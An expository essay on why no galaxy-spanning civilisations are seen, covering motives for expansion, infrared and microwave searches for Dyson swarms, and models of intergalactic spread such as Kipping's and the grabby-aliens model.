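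Civilisations may not care enough about the distant future to spread across a galaxy. Haqq-Misra and Baum mention an economic argument that aliens, like humans, would lack the patience to save resources for colonising space. Suppose a civilisation discounts future benefits by 1 percent a year and its ships travel at 0.1c. News of success from a star 10 light-years away arrives 110 years after launch, when it is worth a third of what it would be worth immediately. From 1,000 light-years away, the news takes 11,000 years and is worth about 10⁻⁴⁸ as much. Such a civilisation would not plan to fill a galaxy, but it might still settle the next star, and its descendants there could make the same calculation about the one after that.

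A civilisation might soon have everything it wanted. Williams (2023), in *Why don't we see robotic civilizations rapidly expanding across the universe?*, describes the mathematician Daniel Vallstrom's argument that extra resources bring diminishing returns, so advanced AIs would prefer to cooperate and have no incentive to colonise entire galaxies. Diminishing returns alone can't establish this, because expansion would take so little energy. Six hours of a star's output is less than a trillionth of what it gives off in a billion years, so even a minute benefit could justify using it. For the argument to hold, the benefit would have to be essentially zero, or expansion would need some other drawback, such as creating rivals.

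Vallstrom also suggests that these AIs might group galaxy clusters together and extend the lives of stars, to prepare for a time when the universe runs short of usable energy. That would be a far bigger project than settling one galaxy, so even an agent with modest needs may want a lot of resources if it intends to meet those needs for ever.

*Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) gives a gloomier reason why growth might stop. Dougan argues that intelligent species invent contraception, their populations shrink, and they eventually die out. Their machines stop too, on this account, because machines are only tools and will never be conscious. But bacteria copy themselves without, as far as anyone knows, being conscious, and a probe could do the same after its makers had died out. Falling birth rates could be common to many species, so they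 are a plausible source of correlated behaviour. Within each species, though, groups that kept having children would make up a growing share of the population, which would work against the decline.

### If AI advises against it

In May 2026, the astrophysicist Sergey Popov proposed another reason why civilisations might make similar choices. In Ivliev's account, Popov argues that civilisations become too complicated for their members to manage, so they hand major decisions to AI. If the desire for a galactic empire comes mainly from prestige or romance, these rational advisers will find it unattractive, and the civilisation won't build one.

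This is a serious attempt to meet Brin's standard, because good reasoning might be similar everywhere even if cultures differ. Ivliev accepts that AI might end prestige projects but replies that what is rational depends on one's goals. A civilisation that values its survival still has a reason to make backups, which he expects to be small and quiet.

Popov expects rational AI to discourage expansion, while Omohundro expects it to seek resources, because they assume different goals. An AI advising people who want a comfortable life at home may well tell them to ignore distant stars, but one advising people who want as many happy lives as possible would tell them to build probes. Popov's proposal would explain the silence only if AI made civilisations agree on what they want, as well as on how to get it.

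### A motive for each degree of change

Most of these reasons for expanding are reasons to reach other stars. Far fewer are reasons to harvest their light or convert their planets:

| Motive | Reach every star? | Harvest most starlight? | Convert much of the matter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curiosity | Yes | No | No |
| Insurance | No, a few hundred would do | No | No |
| Guarding against rivals | Yes | Only to prepare for a large conflict | Probably not |
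| Winning the race at the frontier | Yes | Only if it speeds up launches | Probably not |
| As much life or computation as possible | Yes | Yes | Yes, wherever it adds enough |

The argument that one exception is enough has to use the chance that a civilisation would visibly change a galaxy, not just the chance that it would expand. Suppose again that there are 1,000 civilisations, each with an independent 1 percent chance of sending probes to every star. At least one almost certainly does. If only one in a hundred of those expanding civilisations also wants to harvest the starlight, the chance that nobody harvests a galaxy is about 90 percent. If one in a hundred of the harvesters goes on to convert much of the matter, the chance that nobody does so is 99.9 percent. These shares are invented, but they show that even if some civilisation almost certainly sends probes to every star, there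 can still be a good chance that no galaxy looks any different.

A few colonies that changed their minds and harvested their own stars would barely alter the look of a galaxy. If a lineage had spread over 100 billion stars and each colony had a one in a billion chance of deciding to do this, about a hundred Dyson spheres would result, intercepting only about a billionth of the galaxy's light. To change the look of the whole galaxy, the harvesters would have to win over or displace their neighbours, who would already occupy the other stars and might have been sent there to prevent that.

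## What a converted galaxy would look like, and what searches have found

A civilisation that captured much of a galaxy's starlight could use the energy for computing, habitats or anything else, but nearly all of it would end up as heat. The galaxy would look dimmer in visible light and brighter in the infrared. Astronomers have looked for this combination in whole galaxies and around single stars.

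### Light in, heat out

Most searches start from an energy balance that Wright and colleagues introduced in 2014. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The G Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, write it as

α + ε = γ + ν

Each term is a share of the galaxy's total starlight. On the left, α is the covering fraction and ε is energy from other sources, such as fusion or black holes. On the right, γ is waste heat and ν is energy sent away in other forms, such as radio beams. Searchers usually set ε and ν to zero, which leaves γ = α, meaning the structures give off all the energy they absorb as heat.

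If a galaxy like the Milky Way, with the light of 65 billion Suns, had a covering fraction of 25 percent, the collectors would absorb the light of about 16 billion Suns and re-emit it as infrared. The galaxy would be a quarter fainter in visible light, but nobody would notice, because galaxies differ in brightness by far more than that. If the collectors surrounded all kinds of star equally, its visible colours wouldn't change either. An astronomer who estimated the mass of its stars from their light would get an answer a quarter too low.

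The change in the infrared is much larger. A warm body shines most strongly at a wavelength of about 2,898/T microns, where T is its temperature in kelvin, so collectors at 300 kelvin peak near 10 microns. Stars give off very little of their light there. If we treat the stars as bodies at 4,500 kelvin, the collectors in this example outshine the remaining starlight about a hundredfold at 12 microns. Even with a covering fraction of 1 percent, they would be about three times as bright as the stars at that wavelength, so a swarm that small would stand out in a galaxy made only of stars.

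### What else glows in the infrared

Dust in real galaxies absorbs starlight and radiates it as heat, just as a collector does. In an ordinary star-forming galaxy, dust absorbs about half of the visible and ultraviolet light, according to Lacki. Most of this dust is around 20 kelvin, but dust near hot young stars is warmer. Ultraviolet light from these stars also makes large carbon molecules glow at wavelengths around 10 microns.

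An active galactic nucleus, a central black hole that is swallowing gas, causes even more trouble. The dust around it can be as warm as a Dyson sphere and have a spectrum almost as smooth. Which natural source is easiest to confuse with waste heat depends on how warm the collectors are:

| Temperature of the collectors | Peak wavelength | Main natural look-alikes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 K | 5 microns | Hot dust around a black hole; the faint infrared tail of starlight |
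| 300 K | 10 microns | Warm dust around a black hole or young stars |
| 100 K | 29 microns | Cold dust between the stars |

The galaxy M77, about 46 million light-years away, has a well-known active nucleus wrapped in dust, which can closely resemble a swarm. When Curtis and colleagues fitted the galaxy's light with a model that allowed for both, the best estimate was a swarm at 478 kelvin blocking 18 percent of the starlight, with almost no active nucleus. They then excluded light from the centre, since a real swarm would be spread across the disc with the stars. The estimate fell to 10 percent, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

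Astronomers could also mistake a harvested galaxy for a natural one, and could already have catalogued one as a galaxy with an active nucleus or a burst of star formation. Curtis and colleagues added artificial swarms to the measured light of elliptical galaxies and fitted the results with a model that had no swarm in it. With a covering fraction of 50 percent, the estimated brightness of the active nucleus rose about a thousandfold, and the estimated star formation rate of the most massive ellipticals rose about fortyfold.

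A visible-light spectrum can help to distinguish dust from collectors around stars. Hydrogen gas emits a red line that is about 2.86 times as bright as its blue line when no dust is in the way. Dust raises this ratio by absorbing more of the blue line, whereas collectors leave it unchanged. Strong infrared light from a galaxy with a low ratio would therefore be hard to explain by dust. For a single galaxy with a covering fraction of 50 percent, though, this test would typically separate the two explanations by only about one standard deviation, so it is better for picking suspicious galaxies out of a large sample than for settling any single case.

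### Missing light and red galaxies

James Annis published the first search for harvested galaxies in 1999. He looked for missing visible light instead of extra heat. A spiral galaxy's rotation speed closely tracks its brightness, and collectors around the stars would hardly affect the rotation. A galaxy that had lost 75 percent of its light would therefore be a quarter as bright as its rotation implied. Annis examined 57 spirals and 106 ellipticals, and *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* gives his result as an upper limit of 75 percent on the covering fraction. The sample was small and the limit was loose, but the method works whatever the civilisation does with the energy.

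Roger Griffith and colleagues extended the search to about 100,000 galaxies in 2015. They used WISE, a space telescope that had mapped the whole sky at 3.4, 4.6, 12 and 22 microns, and focused on galaxies near enough to appear as more than points. They removed stars, image faults and nearby gas clouds, partly by inspecting some 76,000 images by eye, and narrowed the candidates to the 563 reddest objects. To estimate γ, they modelled each galaxy as only old stars and waste heat. Any glow from natural dust therefore counted as waste heat, so the resulting upper limits are conservative.

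No galaxy had a γ above 85 percent, and only 50 were above 50 percent. Those 50 include Arp 220, a dusty pair of merging galaxies. All of them appear to be natural, although Griffith and colleagues had not checked this rigorously. If a civilisation used another energy source and blocked no starlight, the 85 percent limit would correspond to an infrared output of 5.7 times the starlight, because that output would give the same ratio of infrared to visible light (0.85 to 0.15).

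The search provided little evidence about covering fractions below 50 percent. When Curtis and colleagues modelled the effect of adding swarms of that size to real galaxies, the galaxies' WISE colours still overlapped with those of naturally dusty ones. Griffith and colleagues found five spirals with the visible and ultraviolet colours of old stars but the infrared glow of galaxies making new ones. Their estimated covering fractions are 17 to 26 percent, at temperatures of 163 to 239 kelvin. Dust hiding young stars seems a much more likely explanation, but the group listed the five among its best candidates until someone could check.

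A completely enclosed galaxy might also turn up in radio surveys as a cloud of hydrogen with no visible stars. Griffith and colleagues checked 1,732 objects from two hydrogen surveys and found none that glowed brightly in infrared but gave off little or no visible light.

### Galaxies enclosed whole

WISE would miss a galaxy inside one enormous cold screen, like the cloud of tiny antennas that Lacki imagined. The screen's temperature T follows from the formula for a Dyson sphere, with a term added for the microwave background that fills space:

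T⁴ = T₀⁴ + L/(4πR²σ)

Here T₀ is the background temperature, 2.7 kelvin, L is the galaxy's luminosity and R is the screen's radius. For the Milky Way's luminosity and a radius of 33,000 light-years, T is about 4.5 kelvin. The screen would block the galaxy's visible light and emit microwaves instead.

The *Planck* satellite had already mapped the sky at these wavelengths. Lacki searched its catalogue for objects whose brightness changed between 100 and 217 gigahertz as an enclosed galaxy's would. Nine of the 781 sources he could match at both frequencies fit this pattern. Four were nearby galaxies with natural infrared sources, and another four were a star cluster, two gas clouds and a dusty carbon star. The ninth, near a variable star, remains unidentified, but an enclosed galaxy that bright at 100 gigahertz should also have appeared at 143 gigahertz, and this source didn't.

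*Planck* could have detected an enclosed galaxy like the Milky Way more than 2 billion light-years away. Lacki estimates that the search covered about 3 million galaxies with 300 quadrillion rocky planets. He concludes, from this and earlier searches, that galaxy-spanning societies are so rare that they basically don't exist in the observable universe. The evidence against complete, very cold screens is excellent. But this search would have missed a galaxy with Dyson spheres at 300 kelvin around half its stars, so the broader conclusion depends on the much weaker infrared limits.

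### A ceiling and a fit

Two studies from 2026 give limits of a few percent or less for many galaxies, using very different methods. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, calculate a *flux cap*. They take all the light that WISE recorded from a galaxy at 12 or 22 microns, add three times the measurement error, and calculate how luminous a swarm would have to be to produce that total. This is a ceiling on the swarm's waste heat, since the swarm can't give off more light than the whole galaxy. They repeat the calculation for temperatures from 150 to 600 kelvin and keep the tighter of the two bands' limits.

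For 19,617 galaxies, the median cap is between 500 million and 900 million Suns, depending on the temperature. Huang and colleagues divide this by 30 billion Suns, a round figure for the light of a galaxy like ours, and get covering fractions of 1.7 to 2.9 percent. These percentages depend on the galaxy's brightness, since a cap of 540 million Suns is 1.8 percent of the light of a 30-billion-Sun galaxy but 18 percent of the light of one a tenth as bright.

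Huang and colleagues' limit on how common such galaxies are is less secure. If a search could have found a swarm in any of N galaxies and found none, then fewer than about 3/N of galaxies have one, with 95 percent confidence. They take N to be the number of galaxies whose caps fall below a chosen threshold. For swarms at 300 kelvin that capture at least 21 percent of a Milky Way's light, this gives a limit of 0.016 percent. But any galaxy with such a swarm would have a cap above the threshold, so it would not be counted in N. Their figures imply that N is about 18,600, which leaves roughly 1,000 galaxies, or 5 percent of the sample, bright enough in the infrared that they could contain one. Dust probably accounts for nearly all of that light, but a flux cap can't establish this.

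Huang and colleagues also removed galaxies with the colours of active nuclei or intense star formation, and they acknowledge that this could remove a harvested galaxy too. They report that keeping such galaxies barely changes the limit, but this is not reassuring, because a galaxy with a bright swarm would be excluded from N anyway.

A *fitted limit* requires a model of what the galaxy should look like without a swarm. Curtis and colleagues fitted the light of 129 well-studied galaxies in 24 bands, from the far ultraviolet to 24 microns. The ultraviolet and visible bands indicate how many stars of each age a galaxy has and how much dust lies in front of them, which predicts how much infrared light the dust should give off. The fit then estimates how much waste heat could also be present. Unlike a flux cap, this method can detect a swarm, but it can also give a wrong result if the dust model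 is poor, as it did with M77.

To decide whether a swarm was really needed, they compared models with and without one using the Bayesian information criterion

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

where k is the number of adjustable quantities, n the number of bands and L the probability of the data under the best version of the model. A lower score is better. Adding a swarm adds two quantities, its covering fraction and temperature, which raises the score by 2 ln 24, or 6.4. Curtis and colleagues required the score to fall by more than 8 overall, so the swarm had to make the data about 1,300 times more probable.

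The method was tested 1,419 times by adding artificial swarms at 300 kelvin to the real measurements, with eleven covering fractions from 0 to 50 percent. It detected half the swarms at a covering fraction of 4 to 5 percent in quiet elliptical galaxies, and at about 20 percent in star-forming spirals, where natural dust is brighter and more variable. It produced no false detections among the galaxies with no added swarm.

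In the real data, no galaxy came close to the threshold. Even for the nearest to it, the merging galaxy Markarian 273, adding a swarm made the score worse. Because Curtis and colleagues knew how many artificial swarms they could detect, they could turn this result into a limit on how common real ones are:

| Covering fraction | Artificial swarms detected, out of 129 | Largest share of galaxies that could have one |
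| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 percent | 19 | 14.6 percent |
| 10 percent | 28 | 10.1 percent |
| 25 percent | 112 | 2.6 percent |

These limits are much looser than Huang and colleagues' 0.016 percent, but they are better founded, because a real swarm would have counted as a detection instead of being excluded from the sample. They still assume that the 129 galaxies, which come from an atlas of nearby objects, are typical.

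For individual galaxies, the limits can be much tighter. Among the 29 ellipticals and similar disc galaxies without a dominant active nucleus, the median upper limit on the covering fraction is 0.3 percent. This is lower than the fraction needed for a detection because ruling out a large swarm takes less evidence than establishing that there is one. For galaxies with very dusty nuclei, the limit is much weaker, at 50 to 70 percent.

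About 10 million galaxies have suitable archival data, and Curtis and colleagues plan to search them with a faster method. The main difficulty is that most have measurements only from all-sky surveys. When the group repeated its tests with those 14 or so bands, it did not reliably detect swarms below 15 percent in any kind of galaxy. A larger sample will give a much better estimate of how rare heavily harvested galaxies are, but it won't by itself reveal lightly harvested ones.

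### Searches star by star

Astronomers can look for individual Dyson spheres within the Milky Way. In searches that Griffith and colleagues summarise, Jun Jugaku and Shiro Nishimura examined 545 stars within about 80 light-years, most of them similar to the Sun, and found none with a nearly complete sphere. By the 3/N rule, fewer than about one in 180 such stars has a sphere that complete, assuming the two astronomers would have recognised it. Richard Carrigan studied 11,000 infrared sources across the sky and found only a few weak candidates, most of which looked like dusty stars.

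The largest recent search is Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden. In 2024 its members combined data on about 5 million stars from WISE, the Gaia satellite and a ground-based infrared survey. They discarded young stars, nebulae and poor measurements, which left seven candidates, all small, cool stars called M dwarfs. Each was brighter than expected for such a star at the infrared wavelengths of 12 and 22 microns. The Dyson sphere models that best fit the data had temperatures of 100 to 275 kelvin and blocked 7 to 17 percent of the star's light.

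Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, looked for something unusual about the candidate stars but found ordinary masses, sizes and surface gravities. A disc of debris from colliding planets could produce this much infrared light. However, astronomers had seen such bright discs around M dwarfs only when the star also showed a sign of youth, and the candidates with spectra didn't look young.

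The other suspicion was that the infrared light came from something behind the stars. WISE blurs together everything within about 6 arcseconds at 12 microns and 12 arcseconds at 22 microns. Other astronomers had already found radio emission, which M dwarfs rarely produce but active galaxies often do, close to several candidates. They also found that the infrared light from most of the seven was slightly offset from the star.

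In another *Project Hephaistos* paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) used the James Webb Space Telescope to trace the excess infrared light from two of the candidates, D and E, to distant galaxies. The telescope's images show a galaxy about 1 arcsecond from each star. A Dyson sphere at the fitted temperature would be less than a hundredth of an arcsecond across, far too small for the telescope to separate from the star. At 15 microns, the star provides only about 2 percent of the light in D and 10 percent in E. Spectra show that the galaxy near D probably has a dusty active nucleus and that the one near E is forming stars rapidly. The stars show no sign of extra heat at the wavelengths where the group could measure them separately.

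The project had originally argued that few of its candidates could be chance alignments like these. The estimated chance of a suitable galaxy lying within 3.25 arcseconds of any given star was about 1 in 80,000, which would produce two or three alignments among the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at both 12 and 22 microns. But a faint star may be among those 200,000 only because a galaxy behind it made it look bright enough. Starting from all 5 million stars raises the expected number to about 60. Zackrisson and colleagues consider 60 too high, since the selection would have rejected many of those galaxies for other reasons, but the original estimate was clearly too low.

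Similar galaxies now seem to be the best guess for the other five candidates, though nobody has confirmed this with comparable images. Dorminey (2026), in *NASA's Webb Telescope Rules Out Two New Dyson Sphere Candidates*, reports Korn's hope that sharper infrared surveys in the 2030s will remove the problem. Even if all seven candidates fail, that won't show that fewer than one star in a million has a Dyson sphere, because the selection also discarded anything that looked like a young or dusty star.

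### How long a swarm would last untended

Searches can find only swarms that still exist at the time the light left them. In 2025 Lacki studied what would happen if a swarm's guidance systems failed. Collectors on randomly tilted orbits keep crossing one another's paths, so the time before a typical one is hit is roughly

t ≈ P/α

where P is the orbital period and α is the covering fraction. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, where P is one year, a swarm with a covering fraction of 25 percent would begin to destroy itself within about four years, and one with a covering fraction of 1 percent within about a century. The chain of collisions would eventually grind the swarm to dust.

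The builders could delay this by arranging the orbits so that they don't cross. But the gravity of planets or companion stars would gradually disturb the orbits, and Lacki finds that they could start to cross within millions of years. Most swarms would therefore need active upkeep to last for much of a galaxy's history. Self-copying machines could provide it long after their makers had died out, as long as the machines kept working.

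If they stopped, the starlight would escape again and the galaxy would soon look natural. If every galaxy was harvested once, at a random time in the past 10 billion years, and the swarms lasted 100 million years, only about 1 percent of galaxies would look harvested at any moment. That is below the 2.6 percent limit that Curtis and colleagues found for a covering fraction of 25 percent.

### What could still escape notice

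A galaxy with a low covering fraction can still contain billions of Dyson spheres. In a spiral like the Milky Way, 10 percent of the starlight equals the output of 6.5 billion Suns. A lineage could build complete Dyson spheres around that many Sun-like stars, and observers outside the galaxy would usually miss them all with the best current method.

A lineage might also prefer faint stars, which are far more numerous and shine for much longer than bright ones. In a 2019 paper that Curtis and colleagues discuss, Lacki considered galaxies where only the stars below some brightness have Dyson spheres. By his earlier estimate, enclosing every star no brighter than the Sun would capture only about 3 percent of a galaxy's light, even though those stars are the great majority. In a spiral galaxy, the waste heat would be well below what Curtis and colleagues can detect.

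Partly settled galaxies are hard to recognise for a similar reason. If a lineage has reached a quarter of a galaxy and captures 20 percent of the starlight there, the covering fraction for the whole galaxy is only 5 percent. Such galaxies should be uncommon if settlement takes at most 100 million years, since that is about 1 percent of a galaxy's age. In the nearest galaxies, astronomers can avoid this dilution by examining small patches separately, but they would still miss small projects. Curtis and colleagues calculate that astronomers in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbour of the Milky Way, could confidently detect us by this method only after we had enclosed the equivalent of every star within 16 to 33 light-years. A complete Dyson sphere around the Sun would be about ten times too faint.

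The largest gap in the searches' temperature coverage is for cold swarms. The fitted limits apply only above 100 kelvin, and *Planck* tested complete screens only a few degrees above absolute zero. Natural dust shines in the range between these, and a civilisation short of energy might want to run its computers there too. Even at 100 kelvin, Curtis and colleagues could detect few swarms in dusty galaxies until the covering fraction approached 50 percent. Far-infrared measurements would help, but temperature alone can't identify the source. When the group added such data for the merging galaxy NGC 7592, the possible swarm component came out at 53 kelvin, and they attributed it to dust because that is a normal temperature for dust. They are very probably right, but a cold swarm could have the same temperature.

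Finally, a lineage could send some of the energy out of the galaxy in narrow beams, or store it for later, instead of releasing it as heat near its stars. Storing a quarter of the Milky Way's light for a billion years, at perfect efficiency, would add only about a million solar masses to the galaxy. But collectors at 300 kelvin would still have to give off at least 5 percent of the light they absorb as waste heat. If they absorbed 25 percent of the starlight, the heat would amount to a little over 1 percent of it, which is too little to detect in most galaxies. The loss of visible light would also be too small for Annis's method, which begins to work only when about three-quarters of a galaxy's visible light is missing.

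## Spread between galaxies, and why observers find themselves in empty regions

A civilisation that can cross its own galaxy may also be able to reach others. If so, we have to explain why none has arrived from millions of other galaxies, as well as why none from the Milky Way has filled it.

### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that travel between galaxies is much like travel between stars. A coasting probe uses no fuel, so a longer trip mainly takes more time, and if the probe's contents can lie inert on a trip between stars, they can probably lie inert on a trip between galaxies.

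Their figure of six hours comes from the fusion rocket, which needs the most energy of their designs. Each probe flies at 0.8c and weighs 15 tonnes, nearly all of which is needed to stop its 30-gram replicator. Sending two probes to each of 762 million galaxies takes 1.52 billion launches and 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules of kinetic energy. If collectors turn a third of the Sun's light into power and the launchers pass half of that to the probes, the Sun provides enough energy in six hours. With a 500-tonne replicator, collecting the energy would take 11,400 years. Both figures exclude the time needed to build the collectors and the flights themselves, the longest of which last billions of years.

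The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away, so slower probes can reach fewer of them. Armstrong and Sandberg also ran the calculation backwards, to count the galaxies from which a probe could have reached us by now:

| Launch speed | Galaxies we could reach | Could have reached us, launching 2 billion years ago | Could have reached us, launching 5 billion years ago |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
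| 0.5c | 116 million | 2.6 million | 77 million |
| 0.8c | 762 million | 9.6 million | 245 million |
| 0.99c | 4.1 billion | 17 million | 388 million |

They consider dust one of the plan's weakest points, and say that ten times as many large grains would make it hard to get beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Their formula suggests that this is mainly a problem for the fastest probes. Ten times the dust raises the number of probes needed per arrival to its tenth power. Over the longest distance, that number rises from 31 to nearly 10¹⁵ at 0.99c. At 0.8c, it rises from less than 2 to at most about 1,000, which would stretch the six hours to about four months.

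The larger number of possible origins makes it harder to explain the silence by luck. Suppose each of the 2.6 million galaxies in the first row had the same chance of sending probes our way 2 billion years ago. By the 3/N rule, unless that chance was below about one in 860,000, probes would probably have reached us. But this calculation treats the Milky Way as a galaxy picked at random. If arriving probes prevent new civilisations from evolving, observers who ask why no probes have come can evolve only in galaxies that nobody has taken over.

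### Filling the universe from a few starting points

In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, the astronomer Kipping (2026) works out how rare expansion must be if much of the universe is still empty. His model has three parameters: the spawn rate λ, which is the chance per billion years that a given galaxy starts an expansion; the speed u of the expansion front; and the start time, which is the earliest any expansion could begin.

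Take one galaxy and let X be the expected number of expansions that would have reached it by now. If expansions start independently and at random, the chance that none has reached it is e⁻ˣ. The share of galaxies that somebody has filled is therefore

f = 1 − exp(−X)

To find X, first ignore the expansion of the universe. A front that started a time t ago has reached everything within a distance ut, a sphere of volume (4/3)π(ut)³. If there are n galaxies per unit volume, new fronts start at a rate nλ per unit volume. Adding up all starting times from the present back to a time T ago gives

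X = ∫₀ᵀ nλ (4/3)πu³t³ dt = (πnλu³/3) T⁴

The fourth power comes from three dimensions of space and one of time. Doubling the time available makes X sixteen times as large.

Kipping takes n to be 0.01 galaxies per cubic megaparsec (a megaparsec is 3.26 million light-years). If fronts start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, T is 9.3 billion years. At 0.1c, a front covers 30.7 megaparsecs in a billion years, so X is about 2.3 million times λ. For half the galaxies to be full, X must equal ln 2, or 0.69, so λ must be about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per galaxy per billion years. Over 9.3 billion years, that is one origin for every 350,000 galaxies.

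Kipping's full calculation, which includes cosmic expansion, gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, or one origin per million galaxies. The static formula gives nearly three times that value because it ignores that galaxies used to be closer together, so an early front passed more of them each year. At speeds close to that of light, one origin per billion galaxies is enough, since X depends on the cube of the speed.

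The start time matters less. A start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang leaves as much time for evolution as the Earth has existed, but no time for the first rocky planets to form. Kipping also tries a start at 7.3 billion years, based on rocky planets around a star about 11 billion years old. With that later start and expansion at 0.1c, one origin per 240,000 galaxies would fill half the universe.

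Kipping describes the half-full universe as the tipping point of a rapid phase transition, and Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) compares it to water turning into steam. The change is sharp as the spawn rate varies, because a tenfold increase takes the universe from half full to 99.9 percent full. Over time, the change is more gradual. In the static formula, a tenfold increase in X takes 1.78 times as long, so a universe that was half full after 9.3 billion years would be 99.9 percent full after 16.5 billion. Cosmic expansion would slow the last stages further. A civilisation could easily find itself in a half-full universe without having arrived at a special moment.

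He also suggests that the spawn rate looks finely tuned, since it must be around 10⁻²⁰ per star per billion years to leave room for us. This seems the weakest part of the paper, because any smaller rate would also leave room for us, and nobody knows what rate we should have expected.

Kipping calls the spread an infection, meaning only that a galaxy stops producing observers like us. The front doesn't have to be visible, and the lineage doesn't have to capture any starlight. Probes that reached a galaxy but left its living planets alone would not count as an infection. A reader of Centauri Dreams wonders whether life on Earth is the result of an infection. If probes spread life, their arrival would create observers instead of preventing them, and the model would not apply.

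### Seeing an expansion before it arrives

Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, had already used nearly the same mathematics, borrowed from the theory of bubbles growing in a cooling universe. His model also ties the rate at which civilisations appear to the formation of Earth-like planets, and includes a delay between the arrival of probes and any visible change. The amount of space filled depends on the appearance rate multiplied by the cube of the expansion speed. Leaving the delay aside, civilisations that are a thousand times as common but expand a tenth as fast therefore fill just as much space.

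In Olson's default scenario, fronts move at 0.5c and visible changes follow 100 million years later. One lineage now starts per billion years in every 100 cubes of empty space, each a billion light-years on a side, or one per 29 million galaxies at Kipping's galaxy density. These lineages would have filled 88 percent of the universe by now, and the change would be visible almost everywhere. In a second scenario, with fronts at 0.94c, half as many origins and a delay of 800 million years before visible changes, they would have filled 98.8 percent, but observers could see this from only 2.5 percent of the places still empty.

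A simple calculation shows how speed hides expansion. Suppose many lineages began at the same time, t years ago, scattered evenly through space. Light has arrived from all those within a distance ct, and the fronts have arrived from all those within ut. Of the lineages within range of light, the share that we could see but that haven't reached us is

1 − (u/c)³

This also holds in an expanding universe if the front keeps a constant speed relative to the galaxies it passes, because expansion affects the reach of light and of the front in the same proportion.

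We can combine this with Kipping's model. If X fronts would have reached a typical galaxy, light from X(c/u)³ origins would have reached it. The chance that no expansion is visible from an empty place is therefore exp(−X[(c/u)³ − 1]). The last column below gives this chance for a half-full universe, assuming every expansion is visible from the moment it starts. The third column ignores cosmic expansion.

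| Front speed | Share visible but not yet here | Warning from a billion light-years away | Chance that an empty place sees nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1c | 99.9% | 9 billion years | Practically zero |
| 0.5c | 87.5% | 1 billion years | 0.8% |
| 0.8c | 49% | 250 million years | 52% |
| 0.9c | 27% | 110 million years | 77% |
| 0.99c | 3% | 10 million years | 98% |

The first row implies that if lineages spreading at 0.1c fill half the universe, they must be hard to see, because light from roughly 700 origins would have reached us. Many of those lineages would look young, and astronomers might not notice one that had filled only a few distant galaxies. But even if a lineage became noticeable only after growing for a billion years, when it would have filled about 1,200 galaxies, the static formula still gives more than 400 lineages old enough to notice.

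At 0.99c, by contrast, we would probably see nothing, no matter how visible the lineages were. Few places could see an expansion coming, and they would have only a short time to do so.

In Olson's second scenario, only 2.5 percent of the empty places should see anything, partly because of the probes' speed and partly because of the long delay before galaxies visibly change. With no delay, the figure would be about 59 percent for the same speed of 0.94c and a universe 98.8 percent full. Suppose probes pass two neighbouring galaxies a short time apart. Each galaxy changes visibly 800 million years later, with the same short interval between them, but cosmic expansion has meanwhile moved them farther apart. The boundary of visible change therefore moves faster than the probes did. In this scenario, it moved faster than light until the universe was 11.5 billion years old. No signal travels faster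 than light, because the probes have already delivered their instructions. The first sign of such an expansion would be changes in one's own neighbourhood.

A long delay also reduces the warning before probes arrive, even without cosmic expansion. For a front that starts a billion light-years away and moves at 0.9c, a delay of 110 million years removes the warning.

Dangers to early life could make expansion easier to see. Olson (2017), in *Life-hostile conditions in the early universe can increase the present-day odds*, considers explosions that sterilise whole galaxies. Early lineages take over places where later ones could have begun, so if explosions hold back the early ones, more lineages may start at around the same time, and more of them may be in view before any has reached us.

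On Olson's assumptions, the nearest expanding lineage is probably very far away. Vidal and colleagues put the typical distance in this kind of model at about a billion light-years. Searches for harvested galaxies nearby would then find nothing, whether or not much of the distant universe is occupied. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) allows that such civilisations may exist out of view or may not exist at all.

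### Hard steps and grabby aliens

Olson chose appearance rates that gave convenient timescales, and Kipping solved for the rate that would leave the universe half full, so neither method shows how full the universe is. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) try to estimate this from data in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and prevents others like us from appearing there.

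They start from a model that the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. In it, evolution has to pass through n steps in sequence, each so unlikely that it would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing one step by time T is then proportional to T, and the chance of completing all n is proportional to Tⁿ. The same mathematics describes cancer, which in humans typically requires six or seven rare mutations in one cell.

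On the few planets that succeed, the n hard steps and the time left over each last about T/(n + 1) on average, however unlikely each step is. Hanson and colleagues use this to estimate n from the Earth's history. They put T, the total window for life, at about 5.4 billion years. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests an n of about 4. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests 12 or 13. They use 6 as a middle value.

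With n = 6, a planet that stays habitable for ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilisation. About 95 percent of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of 2,000. If their planets can support life for that long, nearly all civilisations should appear in the distant future, which would make us remarkably early. Planets of small stars may be poor places for life, because of flares or because one side always faces the star. Hanson and colleagues reply that this removes the puzzle only if it rules out almost all such planets, rather than just making them less suitable.

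The grabby-civilisations model explains our date by a deadline. If grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, a civilisation like ours can appear only before they do. The model estimates how often grabby civilisations arise by treating our date as typical of the dates when they begin. It estimates how fast they expand from the fact that we see none. Most visible territories would look much larger than the full Moon, and expansion slower than about a third of the speed of light fits badly with an empty sky. The preferred estimate is more than half the speed of light.

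With these inputs, grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe. Each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Hanson and colleagues also calculate that we should expect even one other civilisation ever to have existed in the Milky Way only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilisations for each one that becomes grabby.

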